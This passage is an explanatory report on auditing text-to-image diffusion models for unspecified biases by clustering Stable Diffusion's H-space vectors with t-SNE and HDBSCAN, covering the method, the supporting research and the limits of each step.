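# Finding unspecified biases in generative models by clustering their representations with t-SNE and HDBSCAN

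## What is a clustering audit, and what is it meant to find?

A clustering audit searches for biases in a generative model without starting from a list of biases to check. The auditor gives the model thousands of ordinary captions, records the internal numbers the model computes for each one, and uses an algorithm to group the captions by those numbers. The auditor hopes to find the occasional group that follows a feature nobody had thought to test, such as the shape of the plate in a food photograph.

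E. Zhixuan Zeng, Yuhao Chen and Alexander Wong of the University of Waterloo set out the method for image generators in two papers. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024), a workshop paper, described the procedure and tried it on food captions. *SCALEX* (2025) added rules for reading the result and a second, much larger set of captions. They presented *SCALEX* in 2026 at WACV, a computer-vision conference.

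### What the model computes

The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. A text prompt steers every step. As Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) describe in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. At each step, the denoising network takes in these lists and the current noisy image, and returns a cleaner image. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the seed changes.

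The network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns a prompt into a picture. A representation is the list of those numbers at one chosen place in the network, for one input. Zeng and colleagues chose the middle layer, known as H-space, of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available diffusion model. This layer yields 81,920 numbers per caption.

A list of numbers is also a vector, that is, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. So it makes sense to ask how far apart two captions lie. The usual measure in this work is cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

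d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two vectors that point the same way have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1. Training sets all 81,920 numbers, so none of them comes with a label. The audit is based on the assumption that captions with similar meaning for the network have vectors that are close together.

### What counts as a bias

In this report, a bias is any systematic association in how a model fills in what a prompt leaves open, whether or not it harms anyone. This is wider than the everyday meaning, which implies unfairness. For example, the prompt "a pack of roses" gives no colour, so the model has to produce one. Orgad and colleagues call the results "implicit assumptions", which models pick up from correlations in their training data. Red roses are harmless, but when the same researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a CEO", only 4% of the images contained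 female figures, and this came about in the same way.

Gendered professions are the best-documented case. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that never mention gender. A classifier labelled 76.4% of the people in the images as men. Even in the ten occupations chosen as historically female, it labelled 57.6% as men. Women hold 48% of US science jobs, but they made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model.

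Other associations have nothing to do with demographics. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) prompted three models with "a photo of a nurse". As expected, all three produced mostly women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 also produced the vast majority of its nurses in greyscale, and FLUX.1 Schnell, a model from another developer, often showed them in masks. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) had people from several African countries and the US review generated images of their own dishes. The reviewers noticed that the African food was shown in clay bowls too often and that nearly all of the American food was shown on finished wood. Zeng and colleagues also give the examples of chopsticks always appearing with Chinese food and wine glasses always being half full, but they did not measure either.

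An unspecified bias is one that the auditor did not name before looking. Whether a bias is unspecified therefore depends on the auditor, not the model. For example, a model's tendency to depict pilots as men would be an unspecified bias for an auditor who had never thought to count male pilots.

### Testing from a list, and searching without one

Most audits do start from a list. A large recent example is the benchmark that Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, built from 3 domains, 12 tasks and 44 categories. Its fairness part covers gender (two groups), age (four) and race (five). The researchers feed a model 236 neutral prompts, have a trained evaluator sort the people in the images into those groups, and compute

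score = 1 − H(P) / log n

where n is the number of groups, P is the share of images in each group, and H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) is the entropy of those shares. Equal shares give 0. If everyone falls into one group, the score is 1.

A test like this produces a number that researchers can use to compare different models or versions of one model. However, it measures only the attributes on its list, which does not include greyscale or clay bowls.

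A fixed test can also miss a bias that is on its list. Li and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.5 a gender score of 0.002, which corresponds to a split of roughly 47 to 53, close to perfect balance. Yet when Zeng and colleagues prompted the same model for engineers, pilots and construction workers, without stating a gender, only 1.67% of the images in each profession showed women. The two results are compatible because the prompts differ. The benchmark's fairness prompts have the form "a person who is/has ...", completed with character traits, appearance, activities or diseases, and its designers deliberately left out occupations. The scoring method may also contribute to the difference. If the score pools all images before comparing the groups, as a single figure per model suggests, then a model that drew only men for half the prompts and only women for the other half would also score 0.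 A fixed test can therefore miss a bias because of a gap in either its list of attributes or its list of prompts.

Anyone can add a bias to a list once they have thought of it. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested for attractiveness. They collected 51,300 faces from 27 image generators, using prompts that never mention looks, and compared them with photographs of real people. Human raters found the generated faces more attractive for all 23 generators that had enough rated images. This is a clear finding outside the usual categories of gender, age and race, but it came from testing a specific hypothesis. For some prompts, it is hard to think of a hypothesis to test. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) gives bags and "a peaceful scenery" as examples of subjects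 whose biases nobody can specify in advance.

Searching without a list of biases can still miss familiar ones, including gender bias. Korada and colleagues generated 2,000 images from the prompt "A face of a person", recorded their H-space vectors, and used a standard algorithm to divide the vectors into two clusters. The clusters did not line up with male and female faces. The researchers think this is because the vectors mix many attributes together, so gender does not stand out as the main division. Their result may not carry over to the audit described here, which uses many captions rather than one prompt with varying noise, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of a gender cluster as evidence that a model has no gender bias.

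Clustering separates things that differ, so it can't isolate a bias that affects nearly every output, such as a model making almost every face more attractive or filling every wine glass halfway. Because the audit clusters captions, it also can't directly detect a model adding chopsticks to images of Chinese dishes when the caption doesn't mention them. That association could appear only indirectly, for instance if captions that mention chopsticks were grouped with captions of Chinese dishes that don't. Clusters don't show how often something happens, so the auditor has to run a targeted test to find out.

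### The five steps

The auditor first chooses a set of captions. Zeng and colleagues also describe two targeted comparisons, such as comparing "a doctor" with "a female doctor", but these require the auditor to name a concept. For the open search, they use captions that people wrote for other purposes. Their main set is Food500-CAP, which has captions for 24,700 food images. They chose it because food is very diverse, varies by region and takes little specialist knowledge to judge. They also drew a random sample of 500,000 captions from LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. The choice of captions limits which biases the audit can find. For example, an audit that uses only food captions can't find biases in how a model depicts pilots.

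Next the auditor extracts a vector for each caption by running the model as if to generate a picture and saving the numbers from the chosen layer. All captions in one map share a seed, so differences between vectors come from the words, not the starting noise. Extraction takes about 1.1 seconds per caption for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a single graphics card, which adds up to about seven and a half hours for the food captions and more than six days for the LAION sample.

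The third step is to draw a map. Nobody can look at a space of 81,920 dimensions, so the auditor uses dimensionality reduction, which replaces each long vector with a short one, here two coordinates, while trying to preserve some of the original arrangement. A space of 81,920 dimensions can hold 81,921 points that are all equally far from one another, while a flat sheet can hold at most three. Any flat map therefore has to distort some distances, and methods differ in which ones they distort. Zeng and colleagues use t-SNE, which gives priority to keeping close neighbours close.

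The next step is clustering, which sorts points into groups whose members are closer to each other than to points outside the group, without using any labels. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for regions where points are dense and allows some regions to be denser than others. It leaves points in sparse regions without a cluster, and these are called noise points. According to the implementation notes in *SCALEX*, the clustering runs on the full vectors, and the t-SNE map only displays the resulting clusters.

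Finally, the auditor has to label the clusters. Since every point has a caption, the auditor can give a cluster's captions to a large language model such as ChatGPT and ask what they have in common. Zeng and colleagues regard this as the main practical advance over earlier methods, which found directions in a model's internal space but left a person to generate images and work out what each direction meant. To check the label, the auditor can average the cluster's vectors, add the average to the model's internal numbers while it generates a new image, and see whether the feature appears. The auditor must still interpret what the grouping of these captions shows about the model.

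### Four proposed readings

*Decoding Diffusion* says little about this last question beyond claiming that clusters can reveal hidden biases and associations. *SCALEX* is more specific and gives four rules for drawing conclusions about the model from the shape of the map and its clusters. Zeng and colleagues checked their gender comparisons against generated images but report no comparable test of the four rules. The rules are best treated as hypotheses, and each leads to a prediction that could be checked.

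The boldest claim is that prominent clusters show which concepts the model "considers more important than others". A model does not literally consider anything, so the claim should be that some features of a caption influence the model's internal numbers more than others do, and that prominent clusters form around the influential ones. One cluster of food captions had nothing in common except square plates, and Zeng and colleagues infer that geometry may influence the model more than ingredients do. If so, changing the plate in a caption should move its vector further than changing an ingredient.

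The distance between two clusters is supposed to show how similarly the model represents their concepts, so the pictures it produces for nearby clusters should look alike.

The auditor can check for overlap only where the captions already have category labels, such as the name of a dish. The auditor colours the points by category and looks for categories that overlap, as "chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup" do. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is likely to confuse the two. If so, a request for one dish should produce a picture of the other more often than happens with well-separated dishes.

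In this scheme, outliers are points that lie apart from the rest of their own cluster. They are meant to mark edge cases, where the representation departs from the expected pattern or mixes several concepts, and so to give a clue to how the model tells similar things apart. If they do, images generated from the outliers' captions should show more blends and oddities than images generated from captions in the middle of the cluster.

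## Which vectors are clustered, and what do they carry?

All four readings assume that the distance between two captions' vectors reflects how the model handles those captions. Whether it does depends on which internal numbers the auditor records and what affects them besides the prompt.

### How a U-Net removes noise

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to images and train a network to predict that noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction over a series of timesteps. At timestep t the network predicts the noise ε in the current image x_t. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the finished picture:

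P = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε) / √α_t

The number α_t rises from nearly 0 at the start of generation to nearly 1 at the end, as picture replaces noise. The first estimates are poor, so the sampler puts back slightly less noise than it took out and tries again:

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) P + √(1 − α_(t−1)) ε

Early timesteps set the picture's overall layout, and later ones fill in detail. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture, a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. A separate decoder turns the final grid into pixels.

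Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts noise with a U-Net. The first half of this network shrinks the grid in stages while storing more numbers at each position, and the second half enlarges the grid again. Skip connections copy information from the first half to the second, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the middle. The middle layer has an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, which gives the 81,920 numbers per caption. For SDXL, a larger model in the same family, Zeng and colleagues report a 32 × 32 grid at this layer, or 1,310,720 numbers.

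Stable Diffusion's middle layer, often called a bottleneck, is narrow only in its spatial grid. It holds five times as many numbers as the compressed picture that enters the U-Net, which has 16,384. The prompt also reaches the second half of the U-Net directly, through that half's own layers, so some of its effect on the picture can bypass H-space.

### The evidence for H-space

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) introduced H-space, the output of the generator's middle layer, in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They chose this layer because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds into it. To edit images without retraining the generator, they trained a small network to find a shift, Δh, which they added to the middle layer's output during generation to move the image towards a description such as "smiling face". They measured success with CLIP, a model that places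 images and texts in one vector space.

A change to ε enters the first formula above with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, so over a small step the two effects nearly cancel and the picture barely changes. Kwon and colleagues therefore applied the shift only when computing P.

With that in place, a shift that made one face smile did the same for other faces, and so did the average of the shifts from 20 images. A larger shift gave a broader smile, and a negative one removed the smile, even though training had included no negative shifts. Shifts for different attributes could be added together. Using the same shift at every timestep worked nearly as well as using a separate one for each. Of the other layers tried, shifting the first six produced hardly any visible change, shifting the two next to the middle worked but was difficult to tune, and shifting later layers damaged the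 picture.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) repeated two of these checks with shifts found by a different method. Again, averaging over 20 samples or over timesteps barely changed the edit.

This is good evidence that H-space is useful for editing, though most of it is example images. It is much weaker support for clustering. Kwon and colleagues worked with models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, none of which took a text prompt. They noted that H-space might have a different meaning in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, and that this needed separate research.

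The larger gap is that they tested shifts, whereas an audit clusters whole vectors. If adding a certain shift always produces a smile, we know what one direction in the space does, but two captions with similar meanings may still be far apart because their vectors differ in many other directions.

An observation in their appendix suggests that this problem is real. They also tried a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and found that the space was "not partitioned by classes". A single orange, a pile of oranges, a cut orange and a piece of orange all had different representations. To find a usable direction, the researchers had to collect images that already looked alike. Clustering such vectors might well group a single orange with a single apple rather than with a pile of oranges.

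Directions in H-space also mix attributes. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, measured this by dividing the change an edit made to its target attribute by the average change it made to all other attributes. Kwon and colleagues' method scored 3.2 for smiling but 0.94 for "big nose", so edits meant to enlarge the nose changed other attributes slightly more, on average, than the nose itself. The distance between two whole vectors combines differences in all of these attributes.

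H-space also leaves some things out. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that the middle layer's output over all timesteps determines most of an image's high-level content but doesn't completely specify it. The skip connections are one reason. Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026) report in *Diffusion Mental Averages* that replacing the middle layer's output with an average over many samples often gives inconsistent pictures, because information from other layers still gets through. Kwon and colleagues found that their edits seldom changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject. An audit of H-space may therefore be less sensitive to biases of style and background, such as the greyscale nurses of Stable Diffusion 2.1, than to biases in the main subject.

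### Removing the effect of the timestep

The middle layer produces a new vector at every timestep, so an auditor has to choose which to keep, and the choice matters. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that a few directions dominate at early timesteps, while later timesteps have more directions, each with less influence. Zeng and colleagues add that vectors taken directly from an ordinary run are noisy and hard to interpret, even though trained shifts remain consistent across timesteps.

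Zeng and colleagues address this with a latent consistency model. If a diffusion model adds no new randomness during sampling, each starting noise follows a fixed path to one picture. A latent consistency model learns a function f(z, c, t) that maps any point z on that path, given the prompt c and the timestep t, directly to the final picture. They build theirs by adding LCM-LoRA, a ready-made set of extra weights, to Stable Diffusion. One pass then produces a first version of the picture. Normally the sampler would add some noise back and refine the picture, for two to six passes in all. The auditor keeps only the middle layer's output from the first pass.

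This is fast and gives one vector per caption, but the vectors come from a modified network, and the audit is supposed to be about the original. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons to think the results carry over. First, Kwon and colleagues found that one shift has much the same effect at every timestep. Second, the extra weights are trained to make the modified model reach the same final picture as the original, which should keep the two models' internal representations aligned.

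The second reason is not conclusive, since two networks can produce the same picture from different intermediate numbers. But the extra weights only adjust an existing network, so a complete rearrangement of those numbers seems unlikely. As a test, Zeng and colleagues took shifts such as "male → female" from the consistency model and added them to unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures changed as expected, but the evidence is a handful of example images and again concerns shifts. Zeng and colleagues don't report a more relevant test, which would extract vectors for the same captions from both models and count how often a caption keeps its nearest neighbours.

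### Removing the effect of the seed

The starting noise also affects the middle layer, so all captions in one map share a seed. For a pair of prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a female doctor", Zeng and colleagues subtract one vector from the other under the same seed, repeat this with other seeds, and average the differences. Averaging tends to cancel effects specific to one starting noise, while the effects of the wording remain.

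The food map lacks this extra protection because it uses only one seed, so a cluster could depend on that particular noise. For example, if the noise favours a large round shape in the centre of the picture, captions that fit such a shape might form a cluster that would disappear under another seed.

A shared seed also gives every vector in the map a common part, which comes from the starting noise and affects cosine distance. Suppose two captions have vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 comes from the seed and the other numbers come from the words. Their cosine distance is 0.1, so they look almost identical. Without the shared 3, the distance is 1, because the parts from the words don't overlap. Subtracting the shared part can also change which captions are closest to each other.

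Zeng and colleagues met this problem in a different analysis, where they projected vectors onto a few main directions. They recommend centring, or subtracting each seed's average vector, and show that the groups separate more clearly afterwards. For clustering, they describe computing distances directly on the flattened vectors. An auditor could centre the vectors within each seed, average each caption's centred vectors over several seeds, and cluster the averages.

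### Position stays in the vector

To get one vector from the middle layer, Zeng and colleagues flatten the grid: they write out the numbers from all 64 positions in one long row. This has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The dot product of two flattened vectors, the quantity on top of the fraction in cosine distance, is

u · v = Σ_p u_p · v_p

where p runs over the 64 positions and u_p holds the 1,280 numbers at position p. The top-left corner of one picture is compared only with the top-left corner of the other. If one caption leads to a bowl on the left and another to the same bowl on the right, the matching numbers never meet in the sum. In an extreme case, where all other positions are zero, the two vectors have distance 1 although they describe the same object.

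So layout affects the distance between any two vectors. This may partly explain why one food cluster consists of dishes on square plates, since a plate's outline fills much of the picture.

*Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (Loos and Linhardt, 2025) confirms that the U-Net's representations are closely tied to position. Loos and Linhardt passed 500 photographs of dogs, cats, pickup trucks and volcanoes through Stable Diffusion and trained a linear classifier to predict a grid position's row or column from the numbers stored there. In the lower blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, those around the middle layer, it was right more than 90% of the time on new photographs, compared with one time in eight for random guessing on an 8 × 8 grid. They also found that the representations at the corners are unusually similar to each other, whatever the photographs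 show. They saw the same effects in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-Turbo.

We can't tell from these results how strongly layout shapes the clusters. Layout separates captions when their contents fall in different places on the grid, which Loos and Linhardt didn't measure. A code for "top left" that is the same in every picture can't separate captions, because it adds to the part that all the vectors share, much as the seed does. Loos and Linhardt also used lightly noised photographs and an empty prompt, while the audit uses pure noise and a caption.

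An auditor can easily check whether clusters depend on layout by averaging over the 64 positions, which gives a vector of 1,280 numbers that no longer records where anything is. Clusters that remain after averaging don't depend on layout, while those that disappear probably do. This check matters more for SDXL, whose grid of 1,024 positions preserves the layout in finer detail.

### What the extraction costs

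SDXL needs 6.3 seconds per caption, against 1.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and every further seed means repeating the whole extraction:

| Captions | Model | One seed | Ten seeds | Storage per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,700 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 hours | 3.1 days | 8 GB |
| 24,700 | SDXL | 1.8 days | 18 days | 130 GB |
| 500,000 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6.4 days | 64 days | 164 GB |
| 500,000 | SDXL | 36 days | 1 year | 2.6 TB |

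The times are for a single graphics card, and the storage assumes four bytes per number. Since the captions don't depend on each other, ten cards would cut the time to a tenth. Time and storage are therefore a poor reason to rely on one seed in a food audit. They seriously constrain an audit of half a million captions, where an auditor might do better to run a smaller sample under several seeds.

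### Other vectors an auditor could cluster

An alternative to clustering H-space vectors is to generate the pictures and cluster their CLIP vectors. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues did this to separate different meanings of one prompt, such as "crane", which can produce a bird or a construction machine. They found that CLIP separated such groups more clearly than the diffusion model's own features, and they judged H-space unreliable because its vectors vary with chance and with the timestep. Their task differed from a caption audit, since they varied the noise and kept the prompt fixed, and they didn't use a consistency model to steady the H-space vectors. Their study is still the most direct comparison available.

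Clustering pictures has another advantage: anything the model added without being asked, such as chopsticks beside a Chinese dish, is visible in the picture.

But CLIP is a separate model with its own training and biases, so a cluster may reflect how CLIP sorts images and have little to do with the generator. When Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues averaged the H-space vectors within each CLIP cluster, the pictures this produced often failed to represent the cluster. They suspect that images grouped together in CLIP's space are scattered in H-space. *ELROND* (2026) supports the idea that the two spaces have different shapes. It moved a diffusion model's text input in a straight line from one concept to another, 700 times, and tracked the resulting images in CLIP's space. The paths there were strongly curved, and equal steps in the text input produced unequal steps in CLIP's space. A gap between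 two CLIP clusters therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap inside the generator.

Vectors from the text encoder take the least compute to collect because they require no image generation. They describe the prompt before the image network has processed it, so they can't alone show what that network adds. Zeng and colleagues reject them because directions in text space mainly reflect patterns in language. The encoder does strongly influence the picture, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out, but clustering the single summary vector that CLIP computes for each whole text would group captions by numbers that don't affect the final image. Text vectors are more useful as a baseline, because a cluster that also appears in the text alone can be explained without the image generator.

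A sparse autoencoder tries to solve the problem of mixed attributes. It is a small network that rewrites each vector h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The hope is that each feature comes to stand for one recognisable thing. He and colleagues trained such networks on the middle layer and treated each grid position as a separate input, so that one feature can respond to the same content anywhere in the picture. An auditor could average each feature over the grid and cluster captions by the result.

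The auditor still has to name the features. The usual method is to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, but He and colleagues argue that this works poorly for images. A smile, for example, changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so it is unclear which feature should count as "smiling". They instead use about 1,000 images for each concept to learn which features go with it. This improves the edits a little (the score for "big nose" rises from 0.94 to 1.06), but the auditor has to name each concept first, which defeats the purpose of searching for unspecified biases.

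### Transformers and closed models

In 2022, Kwon and colleagues wrote that all state-of-the-art diffusion models used a U-Net. Developers have since built generators around transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Transformer generators pass the picture through a stack of similar blocks and have no narrow middle layer. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method depends on the U-Net and leave transformers to future work.

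An auditor can record vectors inside a transformer, but it is hard to decide where. Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues extended their averaging method to DiT-XL, a transformer that generates images from category labels. They compared blocks and used the output of the last one because it gave the most consistent results. Consistency is a sensible reason to choose a block for averaging, but it doesn't establish that distances between its output vectors reflect differences in meaning, and the researchers describe the search for a counterpart to H-space as an open problem. Until it is solved, an auditor should cluster vectors from several blocks and be wary of a group that appears in only one.

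Recording internal vectors requires access to the model's weights. With a closed model, available only through a website or API, the auditor can collect only pictures and has to cluster vectors computed from them by CLIP or a similar model. If the auditor also can't fix the seed, each caption needs several pictures, whose vectors can be averaged to reduce the effect of chance.

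## How does t-SNE turn the vectors into a map?

The auditor draws the map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The method computes how similar each pair of captions is, puts one dot per caption on a plane, and moves the dots until the similarities between dots match the similarities between captions as closely as it can.

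### From distances to affinities

Write x_i for the vector of caption i. For each caption, t-SNE turns the distances to all the other captions into shares that add up to 1:

p_(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The top of the fraction is a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on x_i. It is high for captions close to x_i and drops quickly with distance, at a rate set by the width σ_i. The bottom adds up the same quantity over every caption except i. The result, called an affinity, is the probability of picking caption j as a neighbour of caption i if neighbours are picked at random in proportion to this curve.

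The formula normally uses straight-line distance. An auditor who wants cosine distance can first scale every vector to length 1, because the squared straight-line distance is then twice the cosine distance.

A single width for all captions would work badly. In a crowded region it would take in hundreds of captions, and in a sparse region almost none. So each caption gets its own σ_i, and the auditor sets only the perplexity, which is the same for all captions:

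Perp(P_i) = 2^H(P_i), where H(P_i) = −Σ_j p_(j|i) log₂ p_(j|i)

H is the entropy of caption i's affinities, here in bits. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. If the affinities were spread evenly over 30 captions and zero for the rest, it would be 30. The algorithm tries different values of σ_i until the perplexity matches the chosen value. A larger σ_i always gives a larger perplexity, which makes the search easy.

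For example, if a caption has only two others around it, at squared distances 1 and 9, and σ_i² is 4, the bell curve gives exp(−1/8) = 0.882 and exp(−9/8) = 0.325. Dividing each by their sum, 1.207, gives affinities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their entropy is 0.84 bits, so the perplexity is 2^0.84, or 1.79. Two equally close neighbours would give a perplexity of 2. If the auditor had set the perplexity to 1.5, the search would have reduced σ_i² to about 2.2, giving affinities of 0.86 and 0.14.

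Because the widths adapt, multiplying all distances by ten makes every σ_i ten times larger and leaves the affinities unchanged. The affinities depend on how close a caption is compared with the other captions nearby.

The affinity of j for i usually differs from that of i for j. An isolated caption may have its nearest neighbour in a crowded group, where every member has many closer neighbours. To get one number per pair, t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of captions, n:

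p_ij = (p_(j|i) + p_(i|j)) / 2n

These affinities sum to 1 over all ordered pairs. Because of the averaging, each caption's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), so every caption has some influence on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton also considered a simpler definition that uses one bell curve for the whole dataset, but an isolated caption would then have almost no affinity with any other, and its place on the map would be arbitrary.

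### Affinities on the plane

Each caption also has a position y_i on the map. For these positions t-SNE uses a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. Like the bell curve, it peaks at distance zero, but it has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls much more slowly at large distances.

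The heavy tail addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, but doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024. A point in a high-dimensional space can therefore have many more points at a moderate distance than a flat map has room for. If the map keeps close neighbours at the right distance, it has to push the moderately distant points much too far out. An earlier method, SNE, used a bell curve on the map as well as in the original space. It pulled each point that was too far out weakly towards the others, and thousands of these weak pulls together squeezed the map into the middle and closed the gaps between clusters.

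Before the division by the total, the bell curve on the plane, exp(−d²), falls to one half at a distance of 0.83 and to one hundredth at 2.1. The t-distribution's curve falls to one half at a distance of 1 and to one hundredth at about 10. Close pairs therefore stay roughly where they were, while less similar pairs can move more than four times as far apart and still match their affinity. Much of the white space between the islands on a t-SNE map thus comes from the choice of curve.

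### What the objective rewards

To measure how badly a map fits, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

C = Σ_(i≠j) p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The measure is 0 if every q_ij equals its p_ij and positive otherwise. It weights each pair by p_ij, the pair's affinity in the original space, so it penalises separating close neighbours more than placing unrelated captions together. Suppose two captions are close neighbours with p_ij = 0.01, and the map puts them far apart, with q_ij = 0.0001. The pair adds 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.046, to the total. If the numbers are swapped, so that the map puts two unrelated captions side by side, the pair contributes 0.0001 × log 0.01, or about −0.0005. This second mistake raises the total only indirectly, because all the q_ij must add up to 1 and a high value for this pair leaves less for pairs that are close in the original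 space.

The objective therefore strongly rewards keeping neighbours together. It hardly penalises putting unrelated captions near each other, and it barely changes if two distant groups are 100 units apart instead of 50. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

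t-SNE is very good at keeping neighbours together. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using affinities computed from a full set of 60,000. When they guessed each digit from the nearest dot on the map, they were wrong 5.13% of the time, compared with 5.75% when they used the nearest image by the original 784 pixel values.

Their map of face photographs is closer to an auditor's situation. It had ten pictures each of 40 people. Most people's pictures formed their own group, but some people's split into two, usually because in some pictures the head was turned, the expression was different or the person wore glasses. The map was accurate in separating those pictures, because they were far apart when compared pixel by pixel. A map of caption vectors will likewise group captions by whatever affects the distances most, which may be layout.

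### Moving the dots

No formula gives the best positions directly, so t-SNE starts with all the dots in a tiny cloud and improves the map step by step. At each step it computes how the cost changes as each dot moves:

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j)(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹

t-SNE then moves every dot a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, a procedure called gradient descent. The formula works like a set of springs. If two captions have more affinity in the original space than on the map, p_ij − q_ij is positive and the spring pulls their dots together. If they have less, it pushes them apart. The last factor weakens the force between dots that are already far apart. Each move also includes part of the previous one, which speeds up the process.

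Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied every p_ij by 4 for the first 50, a trick called early exaggeration. The q_ij still have to add up to 1, so nearly all of them are now too small to match the enlarged p_ij, and pulling dominates. Neighbours contract into tight clumps, leaving a lot of empty space for the clumps to move past each other before the map settles. Van der Maaten's later implementation multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps, which has become standard.

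The original t-SNE compares every pair of points at every step, which van der Maaten and Hinton considered impractical beyond about 10,000 points. The food captions alone make 305 million pairs. Current implementations search only for near neighbours, approximate the remaining forces, and can handle tens of millions of points, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025). Drawing the map therefore takes little time compared with the days spent extracting the vectors.

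### Choosing the perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50 and call the method "fairly robust" to the choice. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested this on simple artificial data and are more cautious. Two well-separated groups appeared as two groups throughout the recommended range, though their shapes changed greatly with the perplexity. At a perplexity of 2, small local variations dominated the map.

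"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" maps 500 points drawn at random from a single bell curve in 100 dimensions, so the data has no real clusters. At a perplexity of 30, the dots are spread almost evenly, but at 2 they seem to form dramatic clusters. With so few neighbours per point, t-SNE preserves accidental groups of two or three points and does little to join them up. An auditor who lowered the perplexity until clusters appeared could easily end up labelling noise.

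A high perplexity has the opposite drawback. Suppose 20 captions form a real group and the auditor sets the perplexity to 100. Each caption must have about 100 effective neighbours, so most of its affinity goes to captions outside the group, and t-SNE pulls the group towards them on the map. Small groups matter here because an unexpected association may well show up in only a few dozen captions.

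No single value suits every group in a large dataset. De Bodt and colleagues compare such settings to the focus of a microscope, since different values bring different features into view. They recommend that authors report which values they tried.

### Choosing the starting positions

t-SNE stops at the first arrangement of the dots that no small movement would improve. Many such arrangements exist, so the map depends on where the dots start. Traditionally they start at random positions fixed by a seed, which is separate from the image generator's seed. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2 on points along a knotted loop. Two runs produced a circle, and three broke the loop where the data had no break. At a perplexity of 50, the results of all five runs agreed.

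t-SNE can instead start from a rough but sensible map made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the first two of these directions give each caption a starting position. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, tested both kinds of start on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE reproduced the circle when it started from PCA but produced a knot when it started from random positions. The forces pull close neighbours together but do little to correct the overall arrangement, so a tangle at the beginning tends to remain.

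They then compared the two starts on three collections of between 320,000 and 820,000 biological cells. One measure was the correlation between distances in the original data and distances on the map. The other was how well maps of random subsamples reproduced the layout of the full map, again as a correlation:

| Dataset | Distances, random start | Distances, PCA start | Layout, random start | Layout, PCA start |
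|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samusik | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Wong | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Han | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

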